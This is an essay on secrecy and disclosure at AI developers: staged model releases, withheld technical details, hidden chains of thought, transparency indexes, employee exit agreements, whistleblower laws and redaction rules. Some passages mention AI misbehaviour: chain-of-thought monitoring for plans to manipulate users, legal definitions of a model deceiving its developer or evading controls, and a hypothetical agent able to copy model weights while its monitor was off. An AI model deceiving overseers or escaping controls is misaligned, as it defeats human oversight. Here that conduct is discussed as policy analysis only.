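EFF, a digital rights group, criticized OpenAI for publishing only a bullet-point list of general risks. It argued that this left independent researchers with no real risk assessment to examine or improve on, while powerful actors could rebuild the model anyway. EFF wanted academics to have the full model. Other critics pointed out that people had been faking media with Photoshop for years. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fakes had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied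 so heavily on social media as a source of truth.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, but nobody had yet published a full-size version. Within days, a team at Brown University published one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues observed that OpenAI's delay made sense only if the model was hard to replicate. Two members of the team were master's students with no earlier experience of language modelling.

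When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also reported that readers in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI's software for recognising GPT-2's text was right about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

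That last finding is weak evidence about whether the original decision was right. Before November, potential abusers had only OpenAI's smaller versions and, late in the period, the copy from Brown. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The potential harm may have been exaggerated, or causing it may have required a better model.

The nine months produced measurements of the kind that EFF had found missing. Solaiman (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, defended staged release as a way to leave time for weighing risks and benefits before the next model came out. OpenAI had said exactly what it was withholding and what harm it feared. It let four outside research groups study the unreleased model, and it later released that model publicly.

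### Competition and safety in one sentence

OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, in 2020 without releasing the weights, but its paper gave the model's size, architecture and mix of training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, left out nearly all of this. It described GPT-4 as a transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, OpenAI gave no further details about the architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method.

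The same document also included a long account of GPT-4's risks, with examples of harmful answers that an early version had given to testers. OpenAI was publishing less about how the model worked and more about what it might do, roughly as it had predicted in its 2018 charter.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more pressing reason than safety at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in earlier years. The report did not rank the two reasons or match them to the items on its list.

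Competitive and safety reasons for withholding information need different checks. To test a competitive claim, a reviewer asks whether rivals could profit from the information and whether they already have it. For a safety claim, the reviewer needs to know who could use the information to do harm, and how. The remedies also differ, because an auditor who does not compete with OpenAI could read a competitive secret without harming the company, whereas each additional person who sees working instructions for a weapon adds risk. Those instructions may also stay dangerous for decades, while a competitive secret loses its value once rivals catch up.

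When a developer cites both safety and competition as reasons for a whole list of omissions, a critic has no fixed claim to refute. If a critic showed that publishing GPT-4's size would not help attackers, OpenAI could reply that it would help Google. If the critic then showed that Google had already worked out the size, OpenAI could still cite safety for the list as a whole. Readers also can't tell whether the company would publish an item if only one of the reasons applied.

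There is a serious safety argument for keeping trade secrets. If very fast progress in AI is itself dangerous, then anything that helps a rival build a stronger model sooner adds to the danger. MIRI had this kind of worry. But by this reasoning, every valuable trade secret is a safety secret, and a company's most profitable secrets get the most protection. The argument also doesn't justify withholding facts that wouldn't speed anyone up, such as a broad description of where the training data came from.

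Google later linked the two reasons. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a periodic score of what AI companies disclose, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked Google how much computing power it had used to train Gemini 2.5. Google answered that the number, combined with the model's size and a summary of its data, could reveal its approach to competitors, and that bad actors might then find security weaknesses through reverse engineering. That answer at least describes a mechanism, and the point about combining figures is fair, but it is hard to see which weakness anyone could find from the amount of computing power used.

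In its 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The report did not name the third parties or set a date.

### Hidden chains of thought

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and decided to show users a model-written summary of the chain of thought instead of the raw text. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI again gave several kinds of reasons for its decision.

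OpenAI withheld raw reasoning from users partly because it wanted to monitor that reasoning for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This monitoring works only if training has not taught the model to make its reasoning presentable, and a company has a strong incentive to teach it to do so when customers can read every line. OpenAI also did not want to show users reasoning that it had deliberately left unpolished. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

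The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train models on how their reasoning looks, but a weaker reason to hide the reasoning from everybody, because outside researchers could read it under an agreement without affecting training. Users saw a summary that they could not compare with the original, which left OpenAI as the main judge of whether o1's reasoning was honest.

In January 2025 OpenAI's Chinese competitor DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed its chains of thought in full. A few weeks later OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries of o3-mini's chains of thought, though still not the raw text. The safety argument had not changed in those weeks, so OpenAI could probably have shown more from the start.

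Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. In February 2025 it displayed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an experiment. When it released Claude 4 in May, it began to summarise the longest chains of thought and invited customers who needed the full text to ask for it.

### Review before publication

A company can also block research papers before anyone outside knows they exist. The evidence for this comes mostly from employees who spoke to journalists, and Google is the best documented case.

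Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before studying subjects such as emotion recognition or sorting people by race or political affiliation. In at least three cases, managers asked authors not to portray Google's technology negatively. Google explained on an internal page that seemingly harmless projects were increasingly raising ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal problems. Margaret Mitchell, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her two months later, warned that blocking papers for reasons unrelated to scientific quality amounted to censorship.

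The reasons became more commercial after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to The Washington Post, Google's research chief Jeff Dean told staff in February 2023 that the company would publish papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists at the laboratory. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing the transformer paper, the 2017 Google work on which nearly all current language models depend.

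A fixed embargo is one of the more defensible controls because it ends. In the same article, some of the scientists also said that the laboratory was reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look worse than its rivals, which would be harder to excuse. The presidential order described in the previous section forbids US officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, but companies have no such rule.

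People close to Google DeepMind disputed parts of this account. They said the laboratory still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the new process spared researchers from spending months on work the company would never approve. They also denied that it suppressed papers about security flaws, saying it released them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI, left in October 2024 partly because of limits on what he could publish. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write them, but he felt they had become too restrictive. Wired reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham, on leaving OpenAI, had told colleagues that its economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, responded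 to staff concerns by arguing that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects.

These accounts support the claim that people outside research gained influence over what researchers could say about harm. Only the 2020 reporting on Google described public relations staff taking part in the review itself. Brundage complained about constraints in general, and Cunningham's subject was the economy, though mass job losses would count as a risk.

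### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tries to measure how much the whole industry withholds, or at least how much it discloses publicly, which interviews with a handful of employees cannot show. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and award one point for each sufficient disclosure. For the 2025 edition, two people scored every answer separately and then settled their disagreements. Companies could respond before the scores became final, and their responses raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

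The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers changed nearly everything between editions, so the drop in 2025 may not reflect a real decline.

In 2023, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported scores from 12 to 54 for ten companies, based on public information the index team had gathered. In 2024 the team asked companies to write their own reports, and the companies used these to disclose previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions each. These disclosures accounted for much of the rise in scores that year. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that only 30% of the companies contacted for 2025 agreed to write a report, down from 74%. The team wrote the other six reports, which scored about half as high.

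The questions also changed. Of the 100 in the 2025 edition, 55 were new and 36 were revised. Many were stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by stating that its model generates text, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

Comparing the same companies removes part of the problem. Six appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
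|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

These six scored higher on average in 2025 than in 2023, even though the questions had become harder. Meta and OpenAI fell from the top of the group to the bottom. The average for the nine companies in both of the last two editions fell by about six points, from 55 to 49, much less than the headline drop of 17. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, improved substantially, while the other seven declined.

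The best evidence that developers have become more secretive comes from comparing what they disclosed on the same questions over time. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. Meta had stated how many chips it used to train an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave only their type and the total hours of use. OpenAI stopped naming its supplier of computing power, which it had previously given as Microsoft Azure, even though its long-running partnership with Microsoft was well known.

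The 2025 results also fit the exchange that began with GPT-4. Wan and colleagues gave Anthropic and OpenAI no points for the properties of their training data or for computing power. Both earned four of the five points for describing their safeguards and three of the five for risks, where most of their competitors did worse. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only IBM gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat its risk tests.

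### Grades for sharing information

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, grades AI companies by expert judgement instead of a checklist. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies until June 3, from public sources and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI received a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D-.

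The institute changed less between editions than the university team did. It kept all 35 indicators from winter 2025 and added two, neither of them about information sharing. It also added Mistral and one new expert. The information-sharing category measures disclosure only loosely, because a company could publish everything it knows and still lose marks for its lobbying. About half of the category's ten indicators cover what a company discloses, such as how it intends its models to behave or which serious incidents it has reported. The others include the company's stance on AI laws and whether it has signed particular pledges, one of which is a call the institute organised to prohibit superintelligence.

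Anthropic's B+ and its 46 out of 100 are therefore compatible. Anthropic was the only one of the nine companies to publish both its models' intended behaviour and its system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The experts also liked its position on regulation. Neither publication reveals how Anthropic trains its models, a subject on which the university team found almost no information. The grade also predates the August 2026 risk report with the blacked-out incident.

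### What a low score leaves open

Both indexes record that information is missing, but not whether the company had a good reason to withhold it. The university index weights every question equally, so a company loses as many points for withholding its water use as for withholding its risk tests. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything about a model that cost roughly $10 million to build, but not that OpenAI could do so without greater harm, since rivals would pay far more for the details of a leading model and a thief could do more with them.

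The index helps test a stated reason for withholding information when companies apply that reason inconsistently. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their model weights from theft. Anthropic and Google had both cited security as a reason to withhold other information, yet they described these defences in general terms. Wan and colleagues concluded that disclosure at this level does little or no harm to security.

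The team generally awarded the point to a company that could not publish the information but explained why, either by clearly describing a contractual obligation that forbade disclosure or by saying that it lacked the information and naming the party it depended on to provide it. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions with the same sentence, which said that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google withheld answers to 30 but gave particular reasons for some, such as the danger that someone who knew its data sources could plant poisoned data in them. An outside expert could check that claim far more easily than Anthropic's general statement.

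## Employee agreements and whistleblower protection, 2024 to 2026

Readers can see from a blacked-out passage that a company has withheld something, but they can infer very little from a former employee's silence, because most people who leave a company say nothing about it anyway.

Contracts can silence current and former employees in several ways. A nondisclosure agreement covers information learned at work, such as a failed test. A non-disparagement clause covers criticism, even if it is based entirely on public facts. Some agreements are themselves confidential, so the people who sign them can't explain their silence. A former safety researcher bound by all three who thinks a model is dangerous can't share the evidence, state the opinion, or say that a contract is the reason, so outsiders may never learn of the concern.

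Companies have a good reason to use nondisclosure agreements to protect trade secrets, but a promise never to criticise the company does not serve that purpose.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike's first public explanation was "I resigned," and other former employees said just as little. Piper (2024), in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, attributed this silence to the company's exit agreement, which barred departing employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

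Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, risked losing his equity by refusing to sign, but he eventually kept it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity at nearly $2 million.

OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources said this was a change of policy. A day later the chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that he "did not know this was happening" and should have.

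Documents that leaked the following week made this harder to believe. Vox published a separation letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain" vested units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, told staff that the provision on vested units dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Kwon had signed the letter, and Altman's signature was on some of the company's documents. The signatures show who had the authority to remove the threat, but they don't prove that either man knew about it, because executives sign many papers they have not read closely.

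On May 23 OpenAI backed down and told former employees that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing a majority of them from the non-disparagement clause. OpenAI also promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers. According to Quartz, the release excluded people with mutual clauses, under which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Those were probably senior people who had negotiated their own terms.

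Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email releasing him from non-disparagement but noticed that he was still forbidden to mention that the agreement had existed. He asked OpenAI for permission to disclose it, and the company agreed. Others may have stayed quiet because of the same restriction.

The equity threat may explain less of the silence than it appears to. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, had signed the agreement and could not recall the financial penalty affecting her decisions. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements mattered more, because they prohibit any criticism based on what someone saw inside the company. She also mentioned informal pressures, such as a laboratory becoming less willing to collaborate. OpenAI's reversal changed neither the confidentiality agreements nor the informal pressures.

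### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards Congress created for people who report securities violations.

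An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission. A company can break the rule through contract terms it never enforces. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 to settle a case about exit agreements that made employees give up any reward for reporting violations to the SEC.

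OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked Altman for copies of the agreements. The SEC does not usually confirm or deny investigations, and no penalty or finding against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known.

Even a successful complaint would have helped only a little with safety, because the rule protects reports about breaches of securities law. It covers a report about a dangerous model only if the company has also broken that law, for instance by misleading investors about the danger.

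### A dismissal over a shared document

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the superalignment team, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. In June, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had written an internal memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, especially Chinese ones, from stealing its models and key technical secrets. After what he described as a major security incident, he shared the memo with board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning for it. He said that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being dismissed rather than warned again.

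The alleged leak was a different document, written about six months earlier, in which Aschenbrenner set out ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He sent it to three outside researchers for comment, which he said was normal at OpenAI. He had first checked it for anything sensitive and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was still confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Those dates revealed little new, because in July 2023 the company had publicly given the superalignment team four years to solve its main problem.

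An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security. She also said that OpenAI had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it before he joined. Aschenbrenner's account places the incident after his memo, so the two accounts conflict unless they describe different incidents.

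OpenAI could fairly argue that an internal planning date reveals more than a public target, because it shows what the company really expects. But outsiders can't read the document, and the only people known to have judged its sensitivity had a stake in the answer. Aschenbrenner judged it before he sent it, and his employer judged it months later, after he had annoyed management. He also says that he was about to receive equity worth close to $1 million, and that OpenAI offered to let him have it if he signed the exit papers, which he refused to do.

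A colleague with authority to clear documents could have settled the question in a day, before anything was shared outside the company. The lack of such a check still mattered in October 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI fired three more safety researchers that month for what it called mishandling sensitive information, a charge they dispute.

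### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared involved nothing illegal.

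The letter proposed four principles. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics through their equity. They would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. And they would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed, but wanted people to remain free to raise concerns publicly until then.

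Most of the argument was about the last principle. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protection in general but thought this version would let safety staff disclose whatever they chose. He argued that leaks from a leading laboratory could themselves be dangerous, and that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to meetings if they might later publish what they heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues included her in launch discussions knowing she might object, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her reply addresses the concern about meetings better than the concern about leaks, since objecting in a meeting reveals nothing to outsiders.

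Achiam's worry about leaks is strongest for trade secrets. An engineer on a safety team may not know what rivals already know or what they could do with one more number. The engineer also has nobody to ask, because asking the legal department would reveal the plan to leak.

Aschenbrenner's case supports both sides. He tried to remove everything sensitive, but his employer still considered a line containing a planning date confidential, so perhaps employees do misjudge what is confidential. But if a planning date can count, an employer can find something confidential in almost any document after the fact, and a rule that protects only people who disclose nothing confidential will protect hardly anyone.

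One way around the problem is to report only to someone who will keep the secret, and US law already protects some reports of this kind. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They don't have to work out which information is secret. The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, a gap that was the signatories' main complaint.

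### California, Europe and Congress

California was the first US state to protect some reports of AI dangers that break no law. The law that does this, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes a billing-system engineer who happens to discover a problem, and outside contractors such as those who rated Anthropic's models on the platforms where its biological safeguards were off.

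A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from one of a few causes, such as expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

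The standard is reasonable cause to believe, which means the employee has facts that would lead a sensible person in that job to the same conclusion. Someone who concludes from the logs that a model is escaping its controls keeps the protection even if they are mistaken. A general feeling that the company is moving too fast would not be enough.

Protected reports can go to the state attorney general, to a federal authority, to a manager, or to a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, though an evaluator might understand the evidence much better than a prosecutor's office would.

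Legal protection also depends on who has to prove what. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections were unrelated to the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 makes such cases somewhat easier for employees to win. Once a covered employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

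The European Union protects a wider group of people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. The European AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule while technically complying with it. Contracts can't waive the protection, and a report that meets the directive's conditions does not count as unlawful disclosure of a trade secret.

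Unlike California, the EU sometimes protects people who disclose information publicly. They qualify if they first reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, usually within three months. They can also disclose it publicly straight away if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would probably do nothing. The EU rule is close to the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter, but it still requires a breach.

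In the US Congress, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if neither the danger nor the failure was illegal. As in California, a reasonable belief would be enough for protection. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive twice the lost pay.

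| | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, former staff, applicants | Current and former employees, contractors |
| Legal but dangerous conduct | Only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk | Only if it defeats the purpose of a rule | Yes, for security lapses and poor responses to a substantial danger |
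| Outside recipients | State attorney general, federal authorities | National authorities, European AI Office, sometimes the public | Federal agencies, Congress |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Pending in the Senate |

Twenty-two groups endorsed the bill in a letter to the committee in charge, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Chuck Grassley's office. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to speed the bill up by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending in November. If the Senate and House do not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, it will have to be reintroduced.

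A separate effort in the House could also change California's law. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that two representatives released a draft in June 2026 combining whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies develop models. They then split the draft into several bills. One, the FRONTIER Act, would have moved state frontier safety laws, including California's, to the federal level, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By December one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Without this change, employees in California could lose their existing protection before Congress agrees on a replacement.

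### The companies' own policies

Where the law doesn't protect them, employees depend on their employer's promises. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy gives staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation for good-faith reports about suspected breaches of law or company policy, and confirms that they can go to government agencies. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that no other company in its index had published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders can't judge whether staff are free to speak without knowing these rules.

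Anthropic's main promises on whistleblowing are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report possible breaches of that policy, anonymously or not, and can choose among several recipients. If a report concerns the safety officer who runs the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the reporter from retaliation and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach involving a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

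Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that could discourage current employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. Any such clause it does offer cannot cover safety concerns or stop anyone from disclosing that the clause exists. These terms address both the ban on criticism in OpenAI's old exit papers and the secrecy about that ban. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and had been unclear about whether people could mention them.

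The promise does not release anyone from confidentiality. A former employee can say that Anthropic's monitoring is poor, but the figures that would persuade a sceptic may still be confidential. Anthropic's reporting channel is narrower than OpenAI's in one respect, because it covers only breaches of a single policy on catastrophic risks. Under that policy, Anthropic also expects employees who read its unredacted risk reports to object if the public version leaves out too much, so the promise against retaliation is part of the check on redactions.

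xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went less far in its 2025 risk framework. It said that employees could take concerns about imminent threats to public safety to the relevant government agencies. A threat that is serious but not imminent would not obviously qualify.

Each of these promises comes from a company that might want to break it. An employee could try to enforce one in court, but the company can usually rewrite its policy, and outsiders rarely learn how many reports it received or how it responded.

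### An unreported near miss

Suppose an engineer at a large Californian AI developer finds a wrongly set permission. For nine days, the company's AI coding agent could have copied the weights of an unreleased model to an outside server. The monitor that should have caught this was switched off. The logs show that the agent never tried. The engineer fixes the permission, and managers record the problem as a routine fault and decide to tell nobody outside the company.

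We also assume that the managers have broken no US law. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but most categories of incident in its definition require actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and the agent in this example did not deceive anyone.

The confidentiality agreement covers the logs, the permission and probably the existence of the model, so the engineer needs legal protection to report the fault. The immunity in federal trade secret law does not apply, because the engineer suspects no violation. That leaves SB 53's protection for reports of danger, which depends first on the engineer's job. The law applies if the engineer's work includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but probably not if the engineer maintains servers and found the fault by accident.

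A covered engineer must still have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities *pose* a specific and substantial danger, in the present tense. The permission has now been fixed, so a report that the company was lucky last month would be weak. A report that four other agents have the same kind of access and that nobody has checked them would be much stronger, if the engineer has grounds to believe it. The report would also have to connect the possible theft to a catastrophe, for instance by citing tests in which the model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon.

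The engineer should also read the company's published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so if the company's framework promised to monitor every agent with access to model weights, the near miss was illegal after all. A vague framework gives employees less to report, which gives a cautious company lawyer another reason to prefer one.

A colleague in the Paris office who knew the same facts, however, could plausibly report a breach of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Grassley's bill would let the engineer tell Congress or a federal agency about the fault even if it was not illegal, because it was a security lapse that could have let someone take the technology.

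For now, the safest course for an employee in California is to write to a manager or use the company's anonymous process, and to see a lawyer before going to the attorney general. If the managers do nothing and someone later steals the weights through the same kind of security gap, SB 53 would require the company to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if someone was hurt.

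## Redaction rules in law, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, California, New York and the European Union wrote laws that require AI developers to publish safety documents and set out what developers can leave out. The laws allow redactions on similar grounds, but differ far more over who can read the full text. That access matters because nobody can test a company's reason for a redaction without seeing the redacted text.

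### SB 1047 and the attorney general's access

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required the developer of a very large model to write a safety and security protocol before training it. The protocol would have described the developer's tests, safeguards and conditions for shutting the model down. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the state attorney general.

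A developer could redact the protocol only where "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, trade secrets, or information that state or federal law made confidential. The bill used the definition of trade secrets in California's Civil Code, which resembles the federal one.

The attorney general could have read the full protocol on request, without first suspecting a violation. From 2026 the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor any unredacted material the audit required. The developer would have published the audit report with redactions, and the attorney general could have requested the full version.

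The public would not have had this access, because the bill exempted the attorney general's copies from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom of information law. Developers would not have had to explain their redactions to readers either. Review of the redacted material would have depended on the attorney general's office, which has many lawyers but few people who can judge a test for bioweapons. The auditor would have supplied some of that expertise, but the developer would have been paying for the audit.

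Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. In his own message, Newsom complained that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. He did not object to the redaction rules, but the bill's successor left out the attorney general's access.

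### SB 53 step by step

That successor is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish two kinds of document. The first is a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased model weights. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The second is a transparency report, due by the time the developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must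 summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

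The duty to explain redactions improves on SB 1047, because a reader who sees "monitoring details, removed for cybersecurity" at least knows what to ask about. But it applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Some exception is hard to avoid, since naming the pathogen in a redacted passage could reveal what the redaction was protecting, but this one lets the company decide how much explanation is safe.

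SB 53 gives nobody an express right to read the unredacted text. Its five-year retention rule preserves that text as evidence in case the attorney general later investigates and demands it, but the law does not make clear when the five years begin. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the full protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years. Neither text requires a company to restore a passage once the reason for redacting it no longer applies.

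A developer can also avoid the redaction rules by writing a shorter summary. The transparency report only has to summarise the risk assessments, so a developer that leaves out an awkward result has made no redaction to justify. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A summary that hides a bad result could break this rule, but the state would have to learn of the result before it could enforce the rule.

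### Reports that only the state receives

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are not made public. They are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer picks. This is the only part of the law that routinely gives anyone outside the company information about unreleased models, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

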